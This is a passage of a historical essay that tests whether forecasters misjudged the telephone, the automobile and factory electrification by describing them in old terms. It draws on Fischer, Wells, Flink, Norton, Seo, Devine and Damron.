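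In 1875 Elisha Gray, who later came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office, wrote to his attorney that Bell was wasting his energy on "the talking telegraph", which was interesting science but had no commercial value at present. According to Casson, when the telephone went on sale, the telegraph, fire alarm, burglar alarm and messenger trades already ran wires through American cities. A few men in those trades put telephones on their existing lines. Their customers then wanted to talk to one another, and meeting that demand drew the men into the telephone business. In 1879 Western Union and the Bell investors divided the market by contract, with Western Union taking telegraphy and the Bell investors taking telephony.

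Fischer argues that the men who promoted the telephone saw it as the telegraph's direct descendant and assumed people would use it in the same way. Telegrams are short and practical because the sender pays for each word. The promoters expected telephone calls to be short and practical too, although talking on the telephone cost little. They advertised it for business and household errands and did not intend it for gossip. *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915* (Rourke, 2009), drawing on Fischer's later book, describes early personal advertisements that showed wealthy women ordering groceries and men calling to say they would be late home from the office.

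The dated material below comes from Rourke, from Smithsonian and from CARLI's *Chicago telephone directory (1892)*.

| Year | Source | What it promoted or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1892 | Chicago telephone directory | Long distance as quicker than the mail or the telegraph, with no wait for an answer |
| 1909 | Bell advertisement | The company "had to invent the business uses of the telephone" |
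| 1909 | Survey by a telephone manager | 30% of calls were "idle gossip", averaging 7.5 minutes |
| 1910 | Bell advertisement | Calling to make holiday arrangements, with no mention of calling to give holiday greetings |
| 1911 | California telephone company | An end to loneliness for the farmer's wife |
| 1921 | Bell advertisement | A weekly call to exchange family news |
| 1923 | Southwestern Bell | Something "more vital than distance, speed or accuracy": the customer's voice |
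| 1931 | Bell sales manual | Regular calls to keep up friendships between visits |

The two entries for 1909 seem to conflict. Bell was publicly claiming to have created the uses of the telephone without help, while one manager was finding that customers had created a use on their own and spent a good deal of time on it. The manager disapproved, as did the companies, which complained about frivolous calls and, according to Lienhard's *Telephone Use*, told customers to be businesslike.

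Customers chatted anyway. An etiquette column from the early 1900s, reprinted by Etiquipedia (2016), says under a heading against long conversations that country tradespeople could hardly get through to their customers.

### What the companies missed, and for how long

Managers and advertising departments at the Bell companies failed to see that people at home wanted the telephone for talking to friends and relatives, and would pay for it. They did foresee its commercial value, its spread into homes and a national network. Their mistake lasted about forty-five years, from the first exchange in 1878 to the Southwestern Bell campaign of 1923. The end date is rough for the industry as a whole, because the 1911 advertisement to farm families shows that a local company could see this demand earlier.

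By 1909 at least one manager had the figures and knew that people gossiped on the telephone, but he classed it as waste. "Missed" is therefore the wrong word for the later part of that period, because he saw this use and failed to value it.

People outside the advertising departments foresaw sociable calls almost immediately. In the telephone's first years, the Boston Times joked that a man could now court a girl in China as easily as one in East Boston, and that mothers-in-law would be able to send their voices round the world. A writer in the trade journal Electrical World imagined a lover serenading into the transmitter, safe from shotguns and bulldogs. Heinlein said that no writer had foreseen what the car would do to courting, but jokes about courting by telephone came before the change itself. Bell also predicted that people would use the telephone socially, as Lienhard notes. He did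 so even though he knew the telegraph as well as anyone in the business, having started out trying to improve it.

That makes it less certain that the telegraph comparison caused the mistake, and the companies had other reasons to dislike chat. Many customers paid a flat rate for local service, so a long call cost the company money and earned it nothing. If the gossip calls in the 1909 survey lasted 7.5 minutes each and the others two minutes (a figure invented for illustration), the 30% of calls that were gossip would have taken up more than 60% of the time on the lines. On a party line, one long conversation also kept several other households from calling.

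Contempt for the people talking was also a factor. Smithsonian quotes an early critic who wanted to keep the telephone free of the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women", and some businessmen forbade their wives to use it.

Flat rates are a poor explanation for how companies marketed long distance, though. Companies charged for those calls by the minute, so long family conversations were profitable from the beginning. Yet the 1892 Chicago advertisement presented long distance as a faster telegram, and companies didn't promote it as a way to keep families together until the 1920s. The habit of treating the telephone like a telegraph explains this better than the cost of busy lines does. For local calls, flat rates and prejudice may be a sufficient explanation.

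The companies changed their minds when they saw a threat to sales. Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, explains that by the 1920s managers had realized that more Americans were buying cars than telephones, and they began to advertise the friendly calls that customers already made. In 1929, 42% of American households had a telephone. The share fell in the Depression, which gave the companies another reason to encourage such calls.

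Some people did drop the telegraph comparison and thought of the telephone as a way to bring concerts and news into the home. They provide a small comparison group for testing the claim. Bell's early demonstrations included a recital of Hamlet's soliloquy and organ music sent from Boston to an audience in New York. American Heritage reports that Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary in 1893, which carried news, stock prices, theatre and concerts and eventually gained more than six thousand subscribers. Radio later replaced this use of the telephone.

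This forecast was wrong about the telephone but good about how people would spend their evenings at home. S. C. Gilfillan wrote in 1912 that cheap inventions, including an "electric vision apparatus with telephone", would give people a home theatre by 1930. Most American homes had a television by the mid-1950s, so he was about twenty-five years early. But neither he nor Puskas was considering calls made to socialise, and they drew their comparisons from the theatre and the newspaper, which were even older than the telegraph. Few people described the telephone in new terms, as one might expect for something nobody had owned before.

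### How much changed

Fischer's later book, *America Calling*, complicates the lesson that people draw from his study of advertising. He examined how the telephone affected private life between 1875 and 1940. He used industry documents, advertisements and statistical analysis of census and voter records, and he studied three towns in northern California. He also drew on oral histories from 35 elderly residents (Bicycle Research Project, 2013). Reed thinks Fischer chose some documents too selectively, though the local cases agree with the national statistics.

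Fischer concluded that the telephone became a "technology of sociability", especially for women, and that it "did not radically alter American ways of life", because Americans used it to pursue their existing ways more vigorously. Rayman, who quotes the passage, says that on this reading the telephone was more like the washing machine than like fire. Fischer thought it impossible to prove that most of the grand effects people had forecast ever occurred.

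Later evidence from France supports the same conclusion. Rivière found in *Le téléphone* that half of the people someone talks to by telephone live less than ten kilometres away, and that the telephone narrows a person's circle to a core of close friends and relatives. The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley had expected the telephone to weaken local ties in favour of national ones. If calls mostly follow existing friendships, he was wrong, and so were the pessimists who feared the telephone would harm home life.

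Comparing the telephone to the telegraph kept the companies from seeing a popular use of their product, and they probably lost customers as a result. But on Fischer's evidence, the telephone did not greatly reorganize private life, so the companies missed less than is usually claimed. The clearest case of an old category misleading an industry therefore involves a marketing mistake rather than a missed social change.

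Fischer studied households, however, and the strongest evidence of a lasting social change concerns offices. In 1926 the writer Arthur Pound, in an account reprinted in NCpedia's *Primary Source*, described a car company executive who directed plants, banks, dealers and suppliers by telephone. Pound thought that street layouts and streetcar lines also owed something to the telephone. He was describing de Sola Pool's city of separate factories and downtown towers, which grew out of the short, practical business calls that the telegraph men had in mind. Someone who saw the telephone as a quicker telegram for managers had the right starting point for predicting that city, but still had to ask where managers would put their offices once they no longer had to be near the factory.

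## The automobile: what the press and H. G. Wells predicted

The claim's best-known phrase comes from the car, but the earliest large set of American forecasts hardly mentions cars. Late in 1892 the American Press Association, which supplied articles to newspapers, asked 74 prominent people to describe life in the United States a century later. One of them, the labour leader Terence Powderly, recalls a 600-word limit in *Prediction of What the World Would Look Like in 100 Years*. Newspapers printed the answers in the weeks before the Chicago world's fair of 1893.

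Most of the 74 expected bigger and faster transport, but they were thinking of trains, according to American Heritage's *Predicting the Present*. A review for the American Physical Society (1995) quotes several of them. George Westinghouse, famous for his railway brakes, argued for a steady 40 miles an hour because he thought very fast electric trains would never be profitable. Charles Foster, the Secretary of the Treasury, expected electric trains to run from New York to Chicago in seven or eight hours. John Ingalls, a former senator from Kansas, predicted that citizens would send for a dirigible as they then sent for a buggy.

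None of them seems to have known about the petrol car, which Carl Benz had patented in Germany six years earlier. Foster came closest, predicting that electric carriages would replace horses.

The survey is fairer than a collection of laughably wrong predictions, because the newspapers printed the dull answers along with the silly ones. But it provides little evidence on whether describing the car in old terms led forecasters to miss its social effects. Most of the 74 missed those effects because they never thought of a car at all.

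One of them, the telephone engineer John Carty, described some of those effects anyway. He thought the electric trolley would be among the strongest influences on city life in the next century, and he hoped it would ease overcrowding in the cities and give country people some relief and recreation. Ten years later, writers were predicting the same two effects for the car. Carty was wrong about the vehicle but roughly right about the consequences, whereas Asimov's imaginary forecaster predicts the car and misses the traffic. Carty could do this because any cheap, fast way of getting about would have had similar effects.

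### What the press foresaw

Within four years of the survey, American writers made good forecasts about how cars would change where people lived. In March 1896 a writer in *The Horseless Age*, a trade journal founded the year before, predicted that the car would "make the suburbs easier of access", help country hotels and depress the business of raising horses. The writer also expected land used for horses and their feed to find more progressive uses. *The Social Consequences of Early 20th Century Automobility* (2023) reprints the passage. Suburbs did become easier to reach, and the horse trade collapsed. The forecast about land was less accurate. The Wilson Quarterly's *Autos* (1986) reports that many hayfields went back to brush and forest.

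That journal's title described the car in old terms, but its writers named several of the car's indirect effects when the United States had very few cars.

In 1904 a writer in the New York *Independent* went further and imagined healthy working men leaving cheerful factories in the late afternoon to "glide away in their own comfortable vehicles" to little farms or houses 20 or 30 miles off. In the 1920s the population of Grosse Pointe, outside Detroit, grew by 725%, and that of Beverly Hills by 2,485%. The forecast was right about the direction of change but gave no date. It was wrong at first about who would move, because the early suburban boom left out the working class, according to the *Wilson Quarterly*.

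British writers also saw the possibility. In June 1895 The Spectator's *Horseless Carriages* described how five men in Wimbledon or Richmond might give up their railway season tickets and share a motor waggonette. A six-mile journey would take 45 minutes, against about 20 by train, but the waggonette would leave each man at his office door. By 1901 a contributor to The Spectator expected cheap cars to "enormously facilitate living in the country".

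Suburbs were easy to predict because these writers had already seen other vehicles create them. In 1848 Boston already had 118 commuter trains a day, and by 1900 electric trolleys had stretched some American cities about ten miles from the centre. Anyone who thought of the car as a trolley without rails could project this trend forward, much as Kahn and Wiener later did with computing.

Forecasts about farms were half right. In 1902 a writer in *Outing Magazine* predicted that the car would keep people on the land by ending the loneliness of farm life, which was driving so many of them to the cities. Farm life did become less lonely. By 1926, 93% of Iowa farmers owned cars, and their children rode buses to larger schools. But in the 1920s the farm population fell by 1.2 million while villages and small towns gained 3.6 million people. A farmer's daughter could use the car to take a job in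 town as well as to visit. The *Outing* writer foresaw that the car would make farmers less lonely, but wrongly assumed that they would then stay on the farm.

The historian James Flink collects many such forecasts in *The Car Culture* and argues that public opinion about the car ran ahead of what the industry could build. By 1903 people commonly said that the car would soon replace the horse. Albert Pope, the country's leading maker of bicycles and cars, predicted in 1900 that within ten years the big cities would have more cars than they had horses in 1900. That was almost certainly too early, since the whole country had 458,500 registered motor vehicles in 1910, and New York alone still had about 120,000 horses in 1908, according to American Heritage's *Urban Pollution Many Long Years Ago*.

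Flink also quotes a 1903 complaint in *Motor Age* that buyers wanted a car for the price of a horse and buggy but expected it to go several times as fast and two or three times as far. According to the writer, the public put the car "out of comparison with other means of travel" until the time came to pay for it. If so, ordinary buyers were not picturing a carriage without a horse, although they used the phrase "horseless carriage."

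### Half the space and no manure

The press that foresaw suburbs also expected cars to relieve traffic jams. The *Spectator* writer of 1895 reasoned that an omnibus or a landau would be half as long without its horses. "Think of the effect on the traffic in the Strand or Piccadilly", he wrote. In 1896 a writer in *Scientific American* argued that streetcars blocked everybody else because they ran on a fixed track. If cities removed the rails, paved the street and let motor vehicles pass each other, "the whole volume of traffic would move with less interruption than at present".

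Both writers assumed the number of vehicles would stay the same. Halving the space each vehicle takes eases traffic only if the number of vehicles less than doubles, and it far more than doubled. In Muncie, Indiana, about 125 families kept a horse and buggy in 1890, nearly all of them in business. By about 1906, two years before the Model T, the city and its county had some 200 cars. By 1927 one American in five owned a car. According to The Wilson Quarterly, cars replaced horse traffic in the big cities in the 1920s and caused just as much congestion.

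This looks like the best evidence so far that old terms misled people. A writer who thinks of the car as a carriage without a horse will imagine one car replacing each carriage, and so expect emptier streets. *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, a newspaper article from August 1899, complicates that explanation. It predicted that "every man will have his own automobile" and that cars would dart noiselessly through clean, smooth streets. The article did not assume one car per carriage, yet it still failed to foresee traffic jams. The missing step was to multiply the number of cars by the space each one takes, and that doesn't require a new word for the car.

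The press correctly predicted that cars would rid cities of the filth left by horses, but it missed the pollution from exhaust. Flink estimates that in about 1900 horses dropped 2.5 million pounds of manure and 60,000 gallons of urine on New York's streets every day. The city also cleared away about 15,000 dead horses a year. Flies that bred in the manure carried disease, and the dust got into people's lungs. In 1899 a writer in *Scientific American* promised "streets clean, dustless and odorless", and cities largely got them. Flink argues that nobody foresaw that exhaust would become a more dangerous and expensive pollutant than dung.

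Part of that mistake came from predicting the wrong motor. The 1899 newspaper article predicted that electric cars would displace all others, with coin-operated charging points in city streets and power stations along country roads. A city of electric cars would have had far less exhaust. A forecaster who described the car in entirely new terms but still expected it to run on batteries would have made the same error.

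The mistaken prediction about noise is harder to excuse. In February 1896 *The Horseless Age* promised an end to the clatter of horseshoes and steel tyres on cobblestones. Greg O., in *Greg O's Garage*, observes that horns, buses and louder cars soon replaced that noise. The 1899 article predicted that, with quieter streets, people would no longer need to go to the country for rest, while other writers predicted that the car would take everyone there. Forecasters had also disagreed about whether the telephone would lead people to leave the city.

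Forecasts of cost had the same weakness as forecasts of traffic. The *Spectator* writer put the cost of keeping a horse at £25 a year. At 3,000 miles a year that came to twopence a mile, while petroleum for a small car came to about 0.8 pence. An owner who still travelled 3,000 miles would save money, but one who drove 7,500 miles would spend the whole £25 on fuel. According to Flink, no one foresaw that Americans would spend more per head on cars, roads, insurance and accidents than any conceivable system of trolleys and trains would have cost.

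Many of these forecasters also had a commercial interest in promoting cars. Pope made them, and *The Horseless Age* and *Motor Age* were trade journals. Manufacturers paid for reporters to travel long distances to see new models, and automobile clubs gave them demonstration rides. People in that position had more reason to write about suburbs and clean streets than to look for traffic jams.

### Wells and the one-hour journey

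In 1901 the English novelist H. G. Wells published *Anticipations*, a forecast of the new century. He wrote it as plain argument because he thought a story had to be definite and left no room for alternatives, which made fiction unsuitable for serious forecasting. The second edition (1902) begins with transport, which Wells believed much else depended on.

Wells started with a mistake others had made about the railway. "Few people saw in the locomotive anything but a cheap substitute for horseflesh," he wrote. Engineers had put the first locomotives on existing tramways, which were as wide as the widest cart one horse could pull. So passengers in 1901 still sat in cramped carriages on a track 4 feet 8½ inches wide. He joked that if the biggest horses had been Shetland ponies, trains would be narrower still and would go perhaps twenty miles an hour.

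This is the horseless-carriage argument, made more than sixty years before McLuhan's rear-view mirror. But Wells applied it to the design of a machine, and it proved weaker than he thought, because the old gauge had mattered less than the small size of British rolling stock. A reader named Rudolf Cyrian wrote to tell him that American trains ran on exactly the same gauge, carried wider carriages and averaged more than sixty miles an hour. On some of them passengers could dine and have their hair cut, comforts that Wells had called impossible at present. Wells printed the letter in a footnote.

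Wells's method for cities was better because he now considered what had made them grow. He admitted that he had once forecast London's future by simple extrapolation, which he called a "rule-of-three sum". He had reasoned that if the population had multiplied by seven in a hundred years, it would multiply again in the next hundred, and planners would have to house people in colossal tenements. He now thought this was wrong because it ignored the causes of the city's growth.

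Wells argued that the spacing of towns and the size of cities depended on how far people could travel in the time they had. English market towns stood eight to fifteen miles apart because a farmer had to get there, do his business and get home in daylight. Similarly, Wells assumed that city workers would not regularly spend more than an hour traveling each way. This limit is a constraint, meaning a cost or limit around which people have organized their activities. Wells expected the hour to stay the same while vehicles got faster, so he could work out how far a city might spread.

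The distance a person can cover in an hour is the radius of a circle around the city centre. At a walking speed of four miles an hour, that circle has an area of π × 4², or about 50 square miles.

| Way of getting to work | Distance in one hour | Area within reach |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 miles | about 50 square miles |
| By horse | 8 miles | about 200 square miles |
| Transport at 30 miles an hour | 30 miles | about 2,800 square miles |
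| Wells's expectation for 2000 | 100 miles | about 31,000 square miles |

The area people can reach in a given time grows with the square of their speed. Going from 8 miles an hour to 30 less than quadruples the speed but puts about fourteen times as much land within reach. A modest improvement in transport could therefore relieve the crowding that Wells's contemporaries thought would only get worse. He compared a density of 80,000 people per square mile (four million on 50 square miles) with one of about 1,300 (forty million on 31,000 square miles).

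Wells then asked who would want to move. He thought people would move outwards for the countryside, a garden, a private house and their children's health, while shops, schools, doctors and the pleasure of crowds would keep them near the centre. But he expected parcel deliveries and the telephone to make it less important to live near shops, and schools and doctors to follow families out and create new local centres. Some offices would leave too, since a businessman with a telephone could "sit at home in his library and bargain". Only the pleasure of crowds would still draw people to the old centre, which would become a place for shopping and entertainment.

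Wells called the result an "urban region", a mixture of houses, gardens, farms and small towns rather than a city in the old sense. He expected one to cover nearly all of Great Britain south of the Highlands, and thought a citizen of New York or Philadelphia would be able to live anywhere between Washington and Albany.

Wells also predicted that bus companies would tire of sharing the highway with horses and would build private roads. These would be wide, probably of asphalt, and open only to vehicles with soft tyres. Traffic in opposite directions would keep to separate sides, and branching routes would cross by bridges. Cars and trucks would soon use these roads as well, leaving the railways with coal, timber and other heavy goods.

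Wells described the motorway well but was wrong about who would build it and when. He imagined an Englishman of 1910 reading that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of such roads. New York State built its first landscaped road for passenger cars only in 1921, with public money. According to the Federal Highway Administration, federal engineers first described the Interstate System in a 1939 report to Congress.

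Early forecasts about cars were generally weak on dates. Frederick Lewis Allen (1952) offers a reason in *The Big Change*, where he writes that the car's influence on American life had to wait for a cheap and reliable car, good roads, and plenty of garages and filling stations. Each is a complement, something that must exist before a technology has its full effect. In 1904 only 7% of American roads had any hard surface. A filling station on a dusty country road in 1906 would have gone bankrupt, so the three had to grow together. Wells's forecast included the complements, even repair shops along the new roads, but he had no way to work out how long they would take to develop.

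Wells compared walkers, horses and motors by their speed in miles per hour, so his argument about cities could treat a car as a very fast horse and did not depend on a new idea of the car. He got further than the other writers because he asked what had kept cities small and then worked out what would happen when that limit changed.

### Where Wells went wrong

Much of Wells's book holds up. Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, counted almost 80% of its predictions as at least partly right and about 60% as "extremely accurate", according to The Wilson Quarterly. But Crabtree admired Wells and did the counting alone, and because Wells wrote a continuous argument, Crabtree had to decide what counted as a prediction. People also choose to score Wells because they already remember him for being right, which is the bias Karnofsky tried to avoid.

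Crabtree's list of Wells's misses is more useful than his percentage. In *Discovering the Future* (2008), he reports that the misses were mostly about social and demographic change. The same pattern appears in Wise's sample and in the scores of the three science fiction writers, but it is more striking here because Wells was trying to predict social change and had a method for it.

Wells correctly expected families to move out of the city, partly because he believed women had an "almost instinctive demand" for a separate household. He treated this demand as permanent, and it never seems to have occurred to him that women would one day go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men. The division of labour he expected in the suburbs did not last the century.

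Wells also overestimated populations. He expected New York to reach 40 million people, but The Wilson Quarterly puts the metropolitan area at 19 million. He expected London to go well beyond 20 million, more than twice the actual figure. He conceded that he had no data to calculate these limits. His method gives the area over which people could spread, but not how many people there would be.

The hundred-mile radius was also too large because it required commuters to average a hundred miles an hour, and in busy places traffic slows as more people drive. In 1969 Fredric Appel, a *National Geographic* writer whom the Federal Highway Administration quotes, put the average speed on clogged city streets at closer to 10 miles an hour. By Wells's arithmetic, someone who drove all the way at that speed could reach only about 314 square miles. Wells had noticed that every new street in London produced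 "new whirlpools of traffic" at its junctions, which is more than most of his contemporaries saw. He didn't apply this observation to his new roads, although he imagined them swarming with vehicles.

Wells expected moving pavements in the city centre. He proposed seven platforms side by side in a railway tunnel, each going four miles an hour faster than the one before, so that a passenger could step from one to the next until reaching 28 miles an hour. He thought Londoners might travel this way in thirty or forty years.

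Wells's best-known wrong prediction was about the aeroplane. He believed that people would fly, but in a footnote he judged it improbable that flying would ever seriously change transport. He wrote that a human being was a land animal, easily made "sick and giddy", and had to come down to earth to live. He underestimated how well passengers would tolerate flight, and he never did the calculation for aeroplanes that he had done for suburban trains. His mistake did not come from thinking of the aeroplane as an older kind of vehicle.

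### Who the street was for

In 1901 Wells expected city centres to return to pedestrians. He pointed out that ancient and medieval streets had not been meant for wheeled traffic, and that London's crowd of cabs and omnibuses was recent. The authorities had already begun to restrict heavy vans by day, and he saw no reason for them to stop there.

American cities did the opposite. In *Fighting Traffic*, the historian Peter Norton (2008) argues that before cities could rebuild their streets for cars, people had to change their minds about what a street was for. In 1900 they broadly agreed that streets were for walking, for streetcars and wagons, and for children to play in. Motorists were at best uninvited guests, and as traffic deaths rose in the 1920s, many people saw them as killers. City newspapers called cars "juggernauts".

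Parents and pedestrians saw the deaths as a matter of justice and blamed cars as the newcomers. Police wanted order. Engineers working for downtown businesses wanted efficiency, and a private car used more road space per passenger than a streetcar. All three views supported restricting cars. Harland Bartholomew, the city planning engineer in St. Louis, said in 1924 that no city could afford to make room for all kinds of traffic, and that the first step was to cut unnecessary trips.

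In the mid-1920s the automobile clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who had begun to call themselves "motordom", stopped arguing on those terms. They presented driving as freedom and low speed limits as oppression, and described older customs as out of date. They also promoted new ideas about who was misusing the street. A person who crossed in the middle of the block became a "jaywalker", a word most such people would have objected to in 1920. Norton writes that by 1930 most street users accepted that streets were mainly for motor traffic, although most city families still had no car.

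Norton's account appears to conflict with Flink's, in which Americans welcomed the car and opposition was mostly a rural complaint about speeding that had faded by 1906. But Flink's chapter ends around 1910, before there were enough cars to kill as many people as they did in the 1920s. His evidence also comes largely from the trade press and national magazines, whose writers were more likely to own a car than to have a child killed by one. Both accounts can be accurate for the periods and sources they draw on.

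A few people foresaw a conflict over roads. Wells predicted a tough legislative struggle, but between bus companies and the railways. In 1902 the lawyer for the Long Island Protective Society, which campaigned against speeding, said that his members accepted the car and hoped to harmonize the interests of motorists, horse drivers and pedestrians, the groups that would later be in dispute. By 1922, when that dispute was well under way, *Highways to Heaven* in The Saturday Evening Post came closer to the outcome, predicting that cities would knock down thousands of buildings for wide boulevards and that trunk highways would skirt the towns. It also predicted that walking would become safer and more comfortable.

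To get the whole outcome right, a forecaster in 1900 would have needed to predict who would win a political fight that began some twenty years later. That explanation for the miss doesn't depend on old terms, although one old term may have played a part. People still pictured a *street* as a place for everybody, and few thought a new vehicle could change this. Norton adds that the change is hard to notice afterwards because later readers assume that roads are for cars. Hardly anyone lists it among the things early forecasters missed.

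### The driver and the police officer

The legal historian Sarah Seo describes a change in policing that was just as hard to foresee. *Policing the Open Road* (2019) argues that before the twentieth century most Americans rarely dealt with the police. Then respectable people bought cars and broke traffic laws in large numbers, and the state suddenly had to discipline citizens who thought of themselves as law-abiding.

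The first regulations on drivers looked minor. New York required owners to register their cars in 1901, and by 1910 thirty-six states required registration, mainly to identify speeders. In 1909 only twelve states and the District of Columbia required every driver to have a licence, and in most places people could get one by post. Cities then hired officers to enforce the new rules. Wykstra (2020), reviewing Seo's book, notes that police forces grew from New York to Los Angeles and traffic arrests rose dramatically. Many states created state police, whose duties spread beyond traffic in the 1930s and 1940s.

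Courts had to decide what officers could do once they had stopped a car. In 1916 Arizona officers shouted at a driver, John Bates, to stop, then fired at his car and killed his wife. Prifogle's *Review of Policing the Open Road* recounts that when one of the officers appealed his murder conviction, the court stressed the couple's right to go on their way without interruption. A few years later, officers searched a car without a warrant and found dozens of hidden bottles of whiskey. The Supreme Court upheld that search in 1925, partly because a car can leave before officers can get a warrant.

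Traffic rules were confusing and varied from place to place, so officers had to choose which violations to pursue. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* points to strong evidence that police now use this discretion in racially biased ways when they search cars after routine stops. Wykstra reports that lawyers who examined one such stop in 2015 concluded that officers have "almost complete discretion" to order a driver out of the car.

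The car may not have caused all of this. A critic of Seo's book, writing in Bunk, objects that American police controlled the movements of African Americans and immigrants long before anyone drove. On this view, the car exposed middle-class white people to a kind of policing that others already knew, and gave officers a new place to use old practices. The growth in police forces and powers would still be a social reorganization, but a forecaster who had studied how police treated black travellers in 1900 would have had more evidence to work from than Seo's account suggests.

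Flink's chapter covers the period when a forecast of police stopping motorists would have been most impressive, but it includes none. John Elfreth Watkins came close to the subject in the *Ladies' Home Journal* in December 1900, in predictions that appear in Long Now's *100 year old predictions from 1900*. He wrote that motor vehicles would replace every horse-drawn vehicle then known. His examples were hearses, ambulances, street sweepers and "automobile police patrols", and he noted that motor versions of these already existed. Because he was listing vehicles, he included the police wagon but not an officer whose job was to stop other people's cars.

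The *Saturday Evening Post* writer of 1922 did consider that officer and expected him to become less important. The writer predicted that electric signals would replace him at street crossings, and that he might "disappear altogether" once cities had separated fast traffic from slow. Electric signals did later take over most crossings.

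## Electrification: predictions for factories, homes and cities against measured results

Electricity came to American factories first, then to most homes, and last to most farms. People predicted its effects at each stage. Economists and historians have since measured many of those effects, so these forecasts are easier to check than the ones about the telephone or the car.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

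In 1880 a typical factory ran on one steam engine or water wheel. As Devine explains in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts alongside them, and more belts ran down from the short shafts to the machines.

Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was running, and friction used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. Belts passed between floors through holes that also let fire spread, and workers spent a lot of time oiling bearings and tightening the leather belts.

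Factory owners probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling power. For about a decade, most of them replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept every shaft and belt. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 and found the motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms.

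The next arrangement was group drive, in which an owner replaced the long shaft with several short ones, each with its own motor and a group of related machines. By 1892 the General Electric plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 shops, and managers could shut down any shop that had no work. Shops also no longer had to line up with a main shaft. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to reach with belts.

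Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Owners could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, run cranes overhead, and put lamps and skylights where the belts had been. Factories could also be lighter buildings with a single storey, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*). On one level, materials could move straight from machine to machine. The savings were large, because moving materials had taken more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate cited in *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025).

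### What the engineers expected

The first forecasts were about getting power to a building. In 1888 the electrical engineer Franklin Pope wrote that people had seen at once that if the wires for electric light ran into every building in a town, they could also supply motors there, usually for no more than 8 or 10 cents per horsepower per hour. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electrification Perspectives* (2017) reprints the passage. In 1891 Louis Bell told the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia that electricity was "an enormously powerful and convenient means of transferring power", a description that treats a wire as doing the job of a very long belt.

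Around the same time, the editor of an electrical journal predicted "no greater improvements in dynamos and motors" by 1900, because the best already wasted only about 3% of the energy they took in (Tesla Universe, *Newspaper and magazine articles related to Nikola Tesla*). The forecast was reasonable for motor efficiency, but most of the later gains came from rearranging the factory around the motor.

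The engineer H. C. Spaulding saw part of this in December 1891. He pointed out that if a factory put a new motor on its old shafts, it still lost power to friction and still had to turn every shaft to run a few machines. He proposed a motor for each group of machines. Two years later S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, offered a South Carolina textile mill seventeen motors mounted on the ceiling. Two rival firms had proposed large motors to turn the line shafts, and the mill's owners accepted Paine's bid although it was the most expensive. His system promised cleaner air and no sparks in rooms full of lint, benefits that a comparison of power costs would leave out.

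By 1895 members of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers were saying that the cost of power hardly mattered. Oberlin Smith told them that a difference of 5, 10 or 20% in power use was unimportant beside "the great advantages we are going to get". Members at the meeting also heard a forecast that small electric cranes would revolutionize the handling of materials once belts no longer filled the overhead space. By 1912 engineers took that for granted.

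The arithmetic supports Smith's point. Energy made up 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, and a typical factory that switched to group drive cut its coal use by 20 to 25%. At the top of both ranges, the saving was 0.75% of the total cost.

In 1901 Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers who had installed electric drive. He said output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. The US Government Printing Office had found room for forty more presses without enlarging its building. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that individual motors would soon drive even very small machines, and another engineer, F. B. Duncan, called for a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor.

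By then engineers had described most parts of the new factory. None of the engineers Devine quotes combined those parts into a one-storey plant laid out in the order of the work. They were right about the direction of change but expected it too early. Unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes.

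Damron followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. He compared each mill with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between mills, such as a consistently better manager. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by 10% relative to mills that didn't. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also well ahead of those that combined it with steam or water, but better mills may have been more likely to electrify fully.

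Crocker's figure of 20 to 30% therefore looks high for cotton. His reports came from manufacturers pleased enough with their motors to describe them at technical meetings. But the gains may have been larger elsewhere, since Damron found that electrified factories in other industries produced over 30% more per worker than unelectrified ones. That gap shrank when he tracked the same 1,140 factories from 1915 to 1920, so some of it probably existed before the motors arrived.

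### The productivity delay

The national figures, which come from Devine, show how long the gains took. Both productivity columns use 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power driving machinery | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
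| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 electric motors took over half the work of driving machinery, but output per hour rose by only 28%. It rose by 72% in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, then rose by half.

David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause. Electrification was one such cause, but they also stress the end of mass immigration from Europe. Hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to reorganize. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929.

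The gains came late mainly because scrapping a working steam plant was rarely profitable. Electricity from the big utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and toolmakers were still designing most machines for belts. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, also needed far more motor capacity. If ten machines each need 5 horsepower at their busiest but only 1 on average, one motor of about 10 horsepower can drive the group, since the machines are seldom all busy at once, but ten separate motors must total 50.

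Damron's evidence supports this explanation. Mills that used steam electrified sooner than mills that had already paid for water power. Corporations electrified sooner than partnerships and individual owners, who probably found it harder to raise money. Factories within about 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant also electrified sooner than those farther away.

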